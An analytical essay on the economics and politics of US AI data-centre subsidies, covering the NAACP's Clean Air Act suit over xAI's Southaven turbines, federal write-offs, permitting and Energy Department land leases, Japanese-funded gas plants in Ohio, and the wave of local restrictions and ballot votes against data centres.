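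The pollution can also cross the state line. In the model of Weingast and colleagues, local politicians count a project's side effects against it, but they have less reason to do so when some of the people affected vote in another state. People in Memphis benefit from the tax revenue but have no say over Mississippi's regulators. The cost of the Gravina bridge was spread across a great many taxpayers, whereas here a relatively small number of neighbours may each suffer substantial harm.

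The extent of the pollution is disputed. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, says the 27 turbines could generate up to 495 MW and emit large amounts of nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog. Briefly's *Elon Musk's AI Power Plant Approved in Mississippi, Sparking Community Backlash* reports that a defender of the project told the permit hearing that state regulators and the EPA agreed nobody near the site would breathe unhealthy levels of pollution. These arguments rely largely on what the turbines are expected or allowed to emit. Measurements taken at nearby homes before and after the turbines started would be better evidence of what people are breathing.

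### The lawsuit could put a price on the early start

The NAACP sued xAI and MZX Tech in April 2026. The complaint (NAACP, 2026) alleges that the companies installed and began running the 27 turbines between August and December 2025 without the permit that federal law required. The group later asked for an emergency order after xAI added six more large turbines, according to Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*.

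xAI has had support from both levels of government. The federal Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case in June, as Associated Press' *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit* (2026) reported. Mississippi argues that the suit threatens its power to regulate its own environment, according to Hardiman, in *State of Mississippi defends Elon Musk’s Southaven turbines*. xAI also told a federal appeals court that the military relies on Grok for targeting, as part of an attempt to pause the case.

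The district court has so far allowed the NAACP's case to proceed. Judge Debra Brown rejected the Justice Department's constitutional argument on 19 October (Jones, *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*, 2026). Eleven days later she refused xAI's request to dismiss the suit, ruling that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's federally approved air-quality plan (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026). The ruling weakens an important defence, but she has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

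The NAACP is seeking penalties of up to $124,400 for each day of violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026). A year at that rate would cost xAI $45 million, a small sum for a company spending billions of dollars on chips. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum for a year would be about $1.2 billion, slightly more than xAI's estimated sales-tax saving in Mississippi. Most of any penalty would go to the federal government, not to the people living near the turbines.

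## Federal land, permits and tax rules

The Justice Department's support for xAI in the Southaven lawsuit cost the federal budget almost nothing. Washington also offers data centres tax relief, faster permits and federal land, and it has arranged foreign money for power plants in Ohio. Most of this help is available wherever a company builds, whereas the Gravina earmark was for one bridge in one town. The closest equivalent to the earmark is the Energy Department's effort to get private companies to build AI campuses on a set of old nuclear sites.

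| Measure | Legal basis | Favours particular places? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate write-off of equipment | 2025 tax law | No | In force |
| Loans, grants and other financial support | July 2025 executive order, using existing programmes | Not in the order itself | Commerce Department told to set up an initiative |
| Faster federal permits | 2015 highway act and the July 2025 order | No | In use in Ohio |
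| Leases of Energy Department land | Atomic Energy Act and the department's leasing powers | Yes | Developers chosen for three sites |
| Gas plants in Ohio | US-Japan trade agreement | Yes | Not yet financed |

### The July 2025 executive order

President Trump signed the executive order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* on 23 July 2025. It covers AI data centres that need more than 100 MW of new power. A project qualifies for federal help if its sponsor commits $500 million, if it adds more than 100 MW of demand, if it protects national security, or if one of four cabinet secretaries designates it. Every data centre covered by the order qualifies through its power demand, so the other conditions matter mainly for factories that make parts such as turbines and chips.

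The order directs the commerce secretary to start a financial support initiative, which could include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy a project's output. But the order specifies no amount, and everything in it is "subject to the availability of appropriations". A president can redirect existing programmes but needs Congress to provide new money.

Agencies normally have to study the environmental effects of major federal actions. Another clause of the order presumes that an agency doesn't control a project if it provides less than half the cost, so its aid doesn't count as a major action. A $10 billion campus could therefore receive almost $5 billion in federal aid without the aid itself requiring a review.

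The order also opens data centre projects to FAST-41, a fast-track permitting process that Congress created in the 2015 highway act. Under it, the government publishes a timetable for each federal permit. Quick permits can be very valuable, as xAI's early start in Southaven showed. They help most where a project would disturb streams, wetlands or federal land, and a company building on an ordinary industrial plot may need few federal permits.

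The Energy Department has lent money for power projects under older programmes. In November 2025 it lent Constellation Energy $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, whose output Microsoft has agreed to buy. The subsidy in such a loan is much smaller than the loan. If the loan saved Constellation two percentage points of interest, the subsidy would be worth $20 million in the first year.

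### What the immediate write-off is worth

The 2025 tax law restored the immediate deduction for equipment. Under the ordinary schedule, companies deduct the cost of servers over five years. This takes six tax years because the schedule assumes the servers are put into use halfway through the first. Companies benefit from the immediate deduction only because they save the tax sooner.

Let t be the tax rate, r the discount rate, and dₖ the share of the price that the ordinary schedule lets a company deduct k years after the first deduction. The gain from deducting everything at once, as a share of the price, is

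t × [1 − Σ dₖ/(1 + r)ᵏ], for k from 0 to 5

The table shows this calculation for $1 billion of servers, using a 21 per cent tax rate and an 8 per cent discount rate.

| Tax year | Share deducted | Tax saved | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.00% | $42.0m | $42.0m |
| 2 | 32.00% | $67.2m | $62.2m |
| 3 | 19.20% | $40.3m | $34.6m |
| 4 | 11.52% | $24.2m | $19.2m |
| 5 | 11.52% | $24.2m | $17.8m |
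| 6 | 5.76% | $12.1m | $8.2m |
| Total | 100% | $210.0m | $184.0m |

A company that deducts the full price at once saves the whole $210 million in the first year. The gain is therefore $26 million, or 2.6 per cent of the price. That is about a third of what an average sales-tax exemption saves. A company with no taxable profit gains less, because it has to wait to use the deduction.

The rule costs the treasury less than it is worth to the company, because the government can borrow more cheaply. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, it costs the treasury about 1.4 per cent of the price.

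The write-off still adds up to a large sum nationally. *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics* (Tran, 2026) cites projections that the largest technology companies' capital spending could reach $650 billion in 2026. If equipment makes up the same share of that spending as in Walczak's model, and all of the spending is in the United States, the write-off is worth about $13 billion to the companies and costs the treasury about $7 billion. That cost is about $20 per American, compared with 75 cents for the Gravina earmark. Some of the spending is abroad, so the true figure for these companies is lower.

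The cost of the federal write-off is spread across taxpayers nationwide, but its benefit doesn't go to any particular district. Suppose a company is choosing between Oregon, which has no sales tax, and Ohio, where it would pay $57.5 million in sales tax on $1 billion of servers. It can deduct that tax as part of the equipment's cost. After federal tax, Ohio is $46.9 million more expensive under the ordinary depreciation schedule and $45.4 million more expensive with the write-off. The write-off narrows the gap between the states by $1.5 million and doesn't otherwise affect the choice.

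The AI Now Institute's *Repeal Tax Subsidies Given to AI Firms and Data Center Speculators* calls on Congress to end the write-off for data-centre equipment. C-WIN's *Data Center Construction Fueled by Government Subsidies* (2026), an opinion piece from a Californian water group, describes the 2025 law as designed to speed up data-centre construction, but the write-off also covers factory machines and farm equipment. C-WIN also says data centres must be running before 2030 to benefit, but the equipment write-off is permanent.

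### How the Energy Department chose its sites

In April 2025 the Energy Department listed 16 of its sites as suitable for rapid data-centre construction. It then invited developers to four of them: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). The list of 16 also included the former Portsmouth uranium plant in Pike County, Ohio, according to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*. Portsmouth was not among the four, but in March 2026 it became the site of the largest project of all.

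| Site | Developer | Planned computing campus | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy, part of SoftBank | 10 GW | Grading began in November 2026 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield, with NextEra for power | 1.8 GW | Developers chosen; completion expected in 2031 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | 1 GW | Lease under negotiation in July 2026 |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None | None for now | Proposals turned down by August 2026 |

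ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026), an Associated Press report from the end of July, described the first three projects and mentioned none in Idaho.

The department held a competition for Paducah, asking for offers in November 2025 and announcing the winners in July, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). The companies plan to invest more than $100 billion and create 600 permanent jobs. That is about $167 million per job, more than three times the figure for Meta's enlarged Louisiana campus. State regulators still have to approve the power supply agreement.

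The Department of Energy's treatment of Oak Ridge is harder to explain. *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* (Pounds) reported that companies submitted proposals there too, but the department decided to concentrate on signing leases at Portsmouth and Paducah. Its spokesman gave no further reason. He said that all three sites had suitable land, water, power lines and transport, so those qualities don't explain why the department chose the other two.

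Political favouritism is a possible explanation, but the electoral evidence for it is weak. Trump won all five of these states in 2024, while the longer list included laboratories in Illinois and New York, which he lost. However, those laboratories are close to Chicago and New York City, and the government deliberately put its largest uranium and plutonium plants in thinly populated areas, many of which now vote Republican. Favouritism towards Republican states would also not explain why Tennessee lost out.

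Building on federal land also reduces local government's role in a project, an advantage that a developer may not be able to buy elsewhere. Officials in Paducah welcomed the project there, but the city never had a formal chance to deliberate on it, according to Heatmap's *The Most Important Data Center Election You’ve Never Heard Of* (2026). Even towns that want a data centre often use formal deliberation to bargain for benefits. As more places ban new data centres, a site outside the usual local process becomes more valuable.

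### Portsmouth and the value of a federal site

The Portsmouth plant enriched uranium for weapons and power stations for decades, and its clean-up is still under way. On 20 March 2026 the energy and commerce secretaries broke ground there for a 10-gigawatt (GW) data-centre campus, nearly ten times the present size of New Carlisle. The first phase was to cover 189 acres of the federal site, according to the Department of Energy's *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026). Forster (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* that OpenAI agreed in August to lease about 8 GW for 20 years.

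It soon became unclear how much of the campus would be on federal land. Forster (2026), in *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County*, found that SB Energy had applied for a state permit to build on private land. The company's notice for the federal fast-track process placed the complex "next to" the federal site. SB Energy first planned to use more than 1,000 private acres, then cut the area to less than 500, partly to avoid a cultural site. That change delayed a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, even with the fast-track timetable. The company told Forster (2026), in *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations*, that it still intended to build 10 GW and that the permit application didn't cover the whole campus.

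If neighbouring private land is also suitable, the federal land can't be worth much as a subsidy. Even at $100,000 an acre, 189 acres would cost only $19 million. A lease is a subsidy only to the extent that the rent is below the market rate, and the department didn't disclose the rent in its March announcements. It did say that SB Energy will help pay to speed up the clean-up, but not how much. Taxpayers may therefore make a net gain on the land.

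The area's main attraction is probably its grid connection. The old plant used enormous amounts of electricity, and its closure left room on the power lines. SB Energy makes this point in a stock-market filing quoted in *Route 23, Ohio* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Taxpayers paid for the plant during the Cold War, and a private campus can now benefit from the spare capacity, much as xAI benefited from the Electrolux factory.

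### Japanese money for Ohio's power

The proposed power plants look more like the bridge. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) describes $33.3 billion of Japanese funding for 9.2 GW of gas plants to supply the campus. The money would come from the $550 billion that Japan has committed to invest in the United States under a trade agreement. According to SB Energy's filing, the US Commerce Department and an arm of the Japan Bank for International Cooperation would jointly own the plants through a company.

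The sum is about 150 times the Gravina earmark. The rest of the country gives up something for Pike County in the sense that the two governments could use the money in other states. But this is an investment, and the owners presumably expect to earn money by selling power. The subsidy would be the difference between the terms they offer and those a private investor would demand, and there are no final terms to compare.

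SB Energy said in November that the plants were "not yet financed or constructed" and that it had signed no agreement with any government body on their funding, ownership or operation. Japan's commitments also depend on political and budget decisions. By 10 November, satellite images showed cleared land near the first two data-centre buildings but no foundations. The company expected to start building the first 800 MW before the end of the year and to bring it into use in stages from 2028.

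Private companies are taking some of the risks that governments take elsewhere. SB Energy has promised to pay for $4.2 billion of new transmission lines, according to a fact sheet from the Department of Energy (2026). Nvidia, which will supply the chips, has agreed to cover up to $105 billion of the tenant's obligations if OpenAI can't pay. If the federal government had given a guarantee of that size, taxpayers across the country would have carried the risk of a project in one county.

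Local government is still offering tax relief on top of the federal help. *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day* (Salley, 2026) reports that on 18 November the county commissioners approved non-binding terms completed early that morning. Pike County's draft (2026) would exempt each of up to 17 buildings from property tax for 15 years. In return, SB Energy would pay schools and local governments $1.5 billion if it built all 17.

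The draft also shows how a local deal can win support beyond the places that host the buildings. The company would spread another $300 million around the county, including $500,000 instalments for each township outside the main payment scheme and $5 million instalments for three villages and two school districts. This is "something for everyone" on a county scale, but with the company's money. The company would owe the payments only if a new port authority exempted its building materials from sales tax, so the state would bear part of the cost.

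### Claiming credit without a vote

Congress passed the write-off as a general rule, the president issued the order, and the Energy Department chose the sites under existing powers, so none of these federal measures required Congress to vote on a named data-centre site. A member who wanted a campus therefore had to persuade an official rather than assemble a majority by supporting other members' projects.

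Andy Barr, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, said in the department's announcement that he had "personally advocated with the Secretary" to help make the Paducah project happen, after hearing from local and state officials who wanted it. Members of Congress used the same approach while earmarks were banned, when they asked agencies for local projects by letter or telephone.

Barr's claim suggests pork-barrel politics, but the evidence is mixed. His House district is around Lexington, at the other end of the state, but he had entered Kentucky's U.S. Senate race in 2025 and so had a reason to court voters in Paducah. The department had shortlisted the site and invited offers for it months before the announcement. His lobbying may have made a difference, or he may have claimed credit for a project that was already going ahead.

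The administration had its own reasons to claim credit. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the Japanese money a direct result of Trump's trade policy and mentioned other large projects in Alabama, Pennsylvania, Tennessee and Texas. Steffen (2026) reported in *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio* that in October an assistant energy secretary was in Cincinnati to promote the Ohio plan. A president can spread projects across states much as congressional leaders do, without having to satisfy a majority of legislators each time.

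### Proposals to stop, charge or override

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which would pause new data-centre construction nationwide. Companies could not avoid it by moving to another state, as they can with a local moratorium. They could still build abroad, and the pause would also stop projects that cover their own costs.

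AI Now's proposal deals more directly with the competition between states. Besides repealing federal tax breaks, it would have Congress bar states, counties and cities from giving data centres sales-tax exemptions or property-tax abatements. No state would then lose projects to a neighbour that kept its exemption. A poor county could also no longer use a tax break to make up for a worse location.

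The administration has responded to public anger by asking companies to pay for their own electricity. Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, Oracle, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a compact with the White House, promising to cover the full cost of the new power plants and lines their data centres need. They also agreed to long-term contracts so that households wouldn't pay if a project fell short. The pledge is not binding, as Tran notes, but if companies keep it, it removes much of the subsidy hidden in power bills.

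The Portsmouth campus may start drawing power before the promised supply is ready. The Energy Department says the project complies with the pledge, yet OpenAI expects the first 800 MW to run mainly on the existing PJM grid, where capacity is already short. Until the new gas plants open, the campus could add to the pressure on everyone's capacity prices, even if SB Energy pays for every line built to serve it.

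Federal attempts to override state limits have so far been aimed more at AI rules than at buildings. Trump's December 2025 order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. C-WIN says he ordered the attorney general to attack states that restrict data centres, but the order's proposed federal law to override state AI rules would leave those on data-centre infrastructure in place, apart from general changes to permitting. The order could still encourage lawsuits, though a county that refuses to rezone farmland isn't an obvious target. Leasing federal land is a more practical way around local opposition.

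### Whether national security justifies a particular place

The administration defends all this support mainly on national security grounds. It argues that the country with the most computing capacity will lead in AI, that the United States has to stay ahead of China, and that everyone in the country benefits if it does. If that is right, national taxpayers have a good reason to help pay. The Gravina bridge had no comparable benefit for people in Ohio or Texas.

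The argument works better for the write-off and faster permits than for supporting a particular site. A computer in Oregon contributes as much to national capacity as one in Ohio, so the security benefit isn't by itself a reason to support one county over another. The argument also depends on whether federal help produces more capacity, or produces it sooner. If a campus would otherwise have gone to another American state, moving it to Pike County adds nothing to the country's lead.

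A site can still deserve support if it has something scarce elsewhere. The best argument for Portsmouth is its spare transmission capacity, since new power lines can take years to build. The argument for Savannah River is that its owner, the agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, wants to use the project to bring advanced reactors into service after the project initially runs on gas.

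The case for the sites is weaker on speed. Portsmouth's first computing capacity is due in 2028 and Paducah is due to be finished in 2031, while xAI brought part of Colossus 2 into use about seven months after buying the building. If the next two years settle the race with China, either site would probably contribute little. Over a longer period, 10 GW in one place could matter a great deal if the power becomes available.

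The government would also have a stronger case if it had secured some of the computing for itself. Its announcement says only that the Portsmouth campus "could have dedicated support" for research in fields such as fusion and national security, while OpenAI has a 20-year lease on most of the planned capacity.

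## What host communities receive, and why many now refuse

Federal land is useful to developers partly because so many places now refuse data centres. Pork-barrel theory assumes the host district wants the project, as Ketchikan wanted its bridge.

*Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) reports that by October 2026 local governments in 445 counties had adopted 603 restrictions on data centres, 534 of them that year. On 3 November voters decided 42 local ballot questions about data centres, and by Miklian's count opponents won all of them. Communities probably refuse data centres because most residents of a host district gain little from them, while some bear burdens that nobody outside the district shares.

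### 603 restrictions in 445 counties

Miklian, a researcher at the University of Oslo, listed 2,191 data-centre projects from four public sources. He matched the list with an inventory of local moratoria and other restrictions, covering every American county from January 2017 to October 2026. At least one restriction was adopted in 445 counties, or 14 per cent of the total. Far less than 14 per cent of the country is closed to data centres, because a county counts if a single town in it adopted a restriction, and many restrictions are temporary or apply only to large facilities.

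Most of these counties (256 of the 445) adopted restrictions although the sources recorded no project there at all. Another 147 already had a project when they adopted their first restriction. Some of the 256 may have had a project that was still confidential, and others were probably reacting to what they had seen elsewhere.

An announcement still made a restriction more likely. Among counties with a recorded project, 27 per cent adopted a restriction, compared with 10 per cent of other counties. Counties that adopted one after an announcement usually did so quickly. Thirty-three adopted their first restriction within six months, and nine did so in the following six months. In an average month, about one county in a thousand adopted its first restriction, and an announcement raised that monthly chance by 1.76 percentage points for the first six months.

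Opposition also seems to spread from place to place, though the evidence is thin. In July 2026 Linn County, Iowa, paused new data-centre applications, and seven weeks later the city of Waterloo, in another county, did the same. In Waterloo, the subsidy itself helped to turn people against the project. Miklian reports that residents demanded the pause when they found out that the city had offered one developer tax relief and a site for a dollar.

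### Do restrictions stop data centres?

To test whether early restrictions stop construction, Miklian compared 110 projects in counties that adopted a restriction within six months of the project's announcement with 788 other projects.

| Status in October 2026 | Early restriction | Other projects |
|---|---|---|
| Construction started | 18 (16%) | 370 (47%) |
| Cancelled | 24 (22%) | 71 (9%) |
| Announced but not started | 68 (62%) | 347 (44%) |

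Most of the gap between 16 and 47 per cent reflects the age of the projects. Companies announced 86 of the 110 in 2026, so they had at most ten months to start building. Among projects announced in the same month, and after allowing for size, the gap was 7.9 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval runs from a start rate 16.8 points lower to one 2.0 points higher, so the data are consistent with a large effect or with none.

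The cancellations don't settle the question either, because only eight of the 24 clearly came after the restriction. Ten came before it and six came in the same month.

Construction had started on 17 of the 71 projects where his sources recorded residents organising before the council voted, compared with one of the other 39. He had expected the reverse. One explanation is that a permit application gives residents a specific project to fight, but by then a moratorium on new applications comes too late to stop it. In March 2026, for example, Birmingham, Alabama, paused applications for large data centres for 180 days but let two projects already in the permit process continue.

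This last result needs particular caution because the records of opposition are poor. In a check of 100 entries from one of the main sources, the underlying documents fully confirmed the named opposition group in only seven and partly confirmed it in ten. The restrictions inventory also flags 234 of its 603 entries for further checking. And the study matches projects to restrictions by county, although a city's ordinance applies only within the city. The study provides much stronger evidence that local governments have turned against data centres than that they have stopped them.

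### New York's moratorium and the Texas election

New York became the first state to impose a statewide moratorium on 14 July 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul paused state environmental permits for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more. A guide by the law firm Foley & Lardner, *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026), notes that the pause lasts until a state agency finishes studying the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and host communities. Hochul expects that to take about a year, but her order sets no deadline. The pause applies to incomplete applications, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*, so it spares projects further along.

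The state legislature had passed its own one-year moratorium in June (King, 2026, *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY*). A statewide pause prevents companies from pitting New York counties against each other. It also overrules any county that would have welcomed the tax revenue.

Texas may follow. Governor Greg Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to halt data-centre permits in September, then lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had campaigned on a moratorium. Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45 per cent of planned American capacity.

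Tax breaks were among the grievances in Texas. James Talarico, who won a US Senate seat there, had called for an end to the state's sales-tax exemption for data centres. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) quotes a community organiser as saying that rural voters saw "the same people who are closing our schools" giving billions to data centres. The exemption costs each Texan only about $40 a year, which voters should overlook according to the theory of pork-barrel spending, but school closures gave them something visible to compare it with.

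### How many jobs a host gets

A data centre's supporters usually promise jobs. The jobs it creates are hard to measure because companies choose places with cheap land, good power and fibre connections, and these places were often already growing faster than others. Simply comparing them with the rest of the country overstates the data centre's effect, because it includes growth that would have happened anyway.

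The economists Dany Bahar and Greg Wright compared places that received their first large data centre with places where a company announced one and then cancelled it, because the cancelled sites had presumably passed much the same screening. They used about 1,500 data centres, 52 cancelled projects and employment records from 2003 to 2024, and summarised the results in Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*.

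Employment in data processing rose by 56 per cent over the first decade, but few people in most counties work in data processing, so the estimates imply only about 100 to 200 jobs in a typical host county. Wages did not change, and house prices rose by 2 to 5 per cent. Unlike colocation centres, hyperscale data centres also increased employment in telecommunications, probably because they need high-capacity fibre links and network operations centres nearby.

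These results revise a much more favourable version that Bahar and Wright (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, had released in May.

| | May 2026 version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with | Counties that never had a large data centre | Places with cancelled projects |
| Main industry result | Information jobs up 22% | Data-processing jobs up 56% |
| Jobs in a typical host county | 4,400 across all industries | 100 to 200 |
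| Wages | Up 3% | Unchanged |
| House prices | Up 2%, not statistically significant | Up 2% to 5% |

In May they had estimated that total private employment rose by 4 to 5 per cent. They compared each host with a "synthetic" county, a mix of counties without large data centres, weighted to match the host's employment path in earlier years. This accounts for past growth but not for new causes of growth. If a new power line attracts both a data centre and a factory, the estimate counts the factory's jobs as an effect of the data centre.

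The fall from 4,400 jobs to 200 or fewer exaggerates the revision, because the first figure covers every industry and the second comes from estimates for particular industries. The 500 information-sector jobs in the earlier version are a closer comparison, and the new estimate is still less than half that number.

The new comparison also has weaknesses. It relies on only 52 cancelled projects, and companies don't cancel at random. If some pulled out because the local economy was faltering, the places that kept their data centres would look better than they should. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all donate to Brookings, but the revision made data centres look worse, so there is no obvious sign that the donations influenced it.

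The typical data centre in this research is also much smaller than the newest AI campuses. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle had 935 employees by the end of 2025, several times the estimate for a typical county, but it had also cost tens of billions of dollars.

### Broader gains and higher electricity prices

In *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026) used a different method and found wider benefits. They used two causes of data-centre growth that were unrelated to a county's recent prospects. Some counties were close to long-distance fibre lines before the industry took off, and some had a large share of the country's college-educated urban population in 1980. Both kinds were likely to attract data centres once worldwide demand grew.

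The researchers therefore predicted each county's growth in data-centre revenue as

predicted growth = π₁ × (closeness to fibre × growth in China) + π₂ × (1980 college share × growth in other foreign countries)

where π₁ and π₂ are weights estimated from the data. They then tested whether counties with higher predicted growth did better. Economists call this a shift-share design, because it multiplies a worldwide shift by each county's share of exposure to it. A county in Georgia can't cause data-centre growth in China, so its own economic luck should not affect the prediction.

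The table shows the results for 1995 to 2020. Each figure is the effect of a roughly 2.7-fold increase in a county's total data-centre revenue.

| Outcome | All counties | Compared within the same state |
|---|---|---|
| Total employment | +3.9% | +2.6%, not significant |
| Data-processing employment | +29% | +25% |
| Number of tax returns | +5.9% | +4.2% |
| Total wages on tax returns | +5.9% | +5.6% |
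| House prices | +17.7 points | +13.6 points |
| Electricity price | +0.009 | +0.001, not significant |

The wage result conflicts less with the revised work by Bahar and Wright than it seems to. In the first column, total wages rose by the same percentage as the number of tax returns, so the county had more earners but average earnings stayed about the same.

The estimated effect on electricity prices is probably an increase of about 0.9 cents a kilowatt-hour, or roughly 8 per cent of the average price in 2020. The researchers describe their figures as approximate percentage changes, which would make the increase 0.9 per cent. But read that way, their figure of 0.038 for the average price rise over the 25 years would mean 3.8 per cent, when American prices rose by more than half, or nearly 4 cents a kilowatt-hour. The figures are probably in dollars per kilowatt-hour, because the formula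 the researchers used leaves very small numbers almost unchanged.

This effect nearly disappears when counties are compared only with others in the same state. Perhaps data centres grew most in states where electricity was becoming more expensive for other reasons. But customers of one utility usually pay the same rates wherever they live, and a regional grid spreads costs even further. If a data centre raised prices across a whole state, a comparison between counties in that state would not show the increase.

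The method depends on the doubtful assumption that fibre lines and college-educated residents affected a county's growth only by attracting data centres. Cities with many college graduates have prospered since 1995 for many other reasons, and fibre helps other businesses too. In a later version, Alvarez and colleagues replaced the college measure with others based on terrain and access to fibre lines. They still found gains in employment and wages, along with higher house prices, greater use of public water supplies and, later, higher electricity prices.

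The two teams also measured different things. Bahar and Wright studied the first large data centre in a new place, while Alvarez and colleagues studied the growth of the whole industry over 25 years, including in established centres. A cluster of data centres may attract suppliers that a single one would not. The estimate of 100 to 200 jobs is probably the better guide for a farming county deciding whether to accept its first data centre.

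### Who gains inside the district

The gains that reach the district go to a few groups. Landowners can sell the site for far more than farmland usually fetches. Builders get several years of work, though many may come from elsewhere. The local government can gain a great deal of revenue, as Loudoun County has.

Rising house prices make homeowners wealthier on paper. In a hypothetical county with 20,000 homes worth $250,000 each, a rise of 2 to 5 per cent would add $100 million to $250 million to their total value. By comparison, 200 jobs at New Carlisle's average pay would bring in about $15 million a year. But higher prices hurt renters and first-time buyers, whose wages have not risen. A county-wide average can also hide a fall in the value of homes beside the site.

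The sociologist Harvey Molotch's 1976 account of the "growth machine" fits this better than the theory of pork does. He argued that landowners, developers and friendly officials promote building because they profit from it, while the costs fall on a wider population. Miklian cites a related finding that New York residents were more likely to win a local fracking ban if few landowners in town stood to earn money from gas leases. The land for a data centre usually comes from only one or a few sellers, so most neighbours receive nothing for it.

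A data centre's neighbours get noise, traffic and extra demand on local water. Such side effects are usually small for a bridge, but for a data centre with few jobs they may outweigh every local benefit except the tax revenue.

This makes a property-tax abatement risky politically as well as financially. The local government gives up most of the one benefit that every resident could share, to attract a project that many residents don't want. If St. Joseph County had taxed Amazon in full, it might have been able to offer the people around New Carlisle much lower taxes or better services in return for living beside the campus.

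Higher electricity bills are a weaker reason for a single county to refuse a data centre. If it is built elsewhere on the same grid, the county's residents may still pay more for power and will get none of the tax revenue. Higher bills are a much better reason to support rules for the whole state or region.

Local refusals can also do harm. If the burdens of a data centre fall mainly on its neighbours while people across the country benefit from the computing, each place may turn down a project that would be worth building. This reverses the incentives behind pork-barrel spending and would lead to too few projects instead of too many. The usual remedy is to compensate the host communities, but most siting subsidies go to the company.

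### Confidentiality agreements and early news

Companies often negotiate in secret before residents can object, using confidentiality agreements in which officials promise not to reveal the company's name or plans. Typically, the company or a consultant approaches officials under a code name and buys options to purchase land later at a fixed price. It then negotiates over power, roads and tax. By the time of a public hearing, both sides may have spent money and made promises that they want to protect.

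Companies have a legitimate reason for secrecy. A farmer who knew that Meta was the buyer would ask for more money, and a rival might try to take the site or its power supply. But that reason largely disappears once the company has secured the land, and it doesn't justify hiding the terms of a tax break until shortly before a council votes on it.

Unlike in pork-barrel politics, the people who aren't told about a data centre project often include the host community's own residents. Ketchikan's leaders campaigned openly for their bridge, and the taxpayers who didn't notice lived elsewhere. Platt (2026) reported in *Mixed opinions, limited information about $6.6 billion data center* that opposition to the project in Clarksville, Arkansas, began only after developers started clearing trees.

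Local news can shorten the delay. Miklian searched for early coverage of projects in 191 counties. By the month a project first appeared in his records, journalists had reported on it in 60 per cent of the counties with at least three local news outlets and in 40 per cent of those with fewer. In 15 counties, journalists gave the date of an upcoming meeting or vote, typically 12 days ahead, and residents took part in 11 of those counties.

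Local news coverage seems to help residents take part, but his figures don't support his stronger conclusion that it helps resistance succeed. Residents had organised early in 22 of 95 counties with coverage, compared with 9 of 96 without. Over the next five months, though, councils were about equally likely to adopt a restriction with earlier coverage (11 of 82) as without it (10 of 82).

### Do the opponents speak for the majority?

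Supporters of data centres can reply that the people who fill a council meeting don't represent the town. Some research on housing supports them, finding that homeowners with time to attend hearings have an outsized influence over what gets built. A parent working an evening shift might welcome the tax revenue and never say so. Councils adopted most of the 603 restrictions under public pressure, so the restrictions don't prove that most residents oppose data centres.

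A secret ballot is a better test, since voting takes much less time than campaigning. In the 42 ballot questions that Miklian collected, the share of votes against data centres ranged from 60 to 88 per cent, with a median of 77 per cent.

| Type of question, 3 November 2026 | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Binding bans, moratoria or conditions | 26 | All passed |
| Binding permission for development | 6 | All failed |
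| Advisory support for restrictions | 3 | All passed |
| Advisory support for development | 7 | All failed |

Party made little difference. Of the 38 places he could match to presidential results, 29 had voted Republican in 2024 and nine Democratic. In Ohio, 80 per cent voted against data centres in Trenton, where Donald Trump won 77 per cent of the two-party vote, and 82 per cent did in Granville, where Kamala Harris won 65 per cent.

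Voters in Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, also recalled their mayor and two city commissioners over their support for the project, Stanciuc reported. By contrast, a politician who secures a bridge for the district expects to gain votes.

Byrne (2026), in *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*, found that citizens' petitions had put 31 of 38 measures on the ballot. People are most likely to organise a petition where they expect to win, so the places that voted are not a random sample. But wider polls also found opposition. In a national exit poll by NBC News, 76 per cent of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. A poll in October found 71 per cent of Ohioans in favour of a temporary ban, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. So in most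 places, the majority seems to agree with the opponents.

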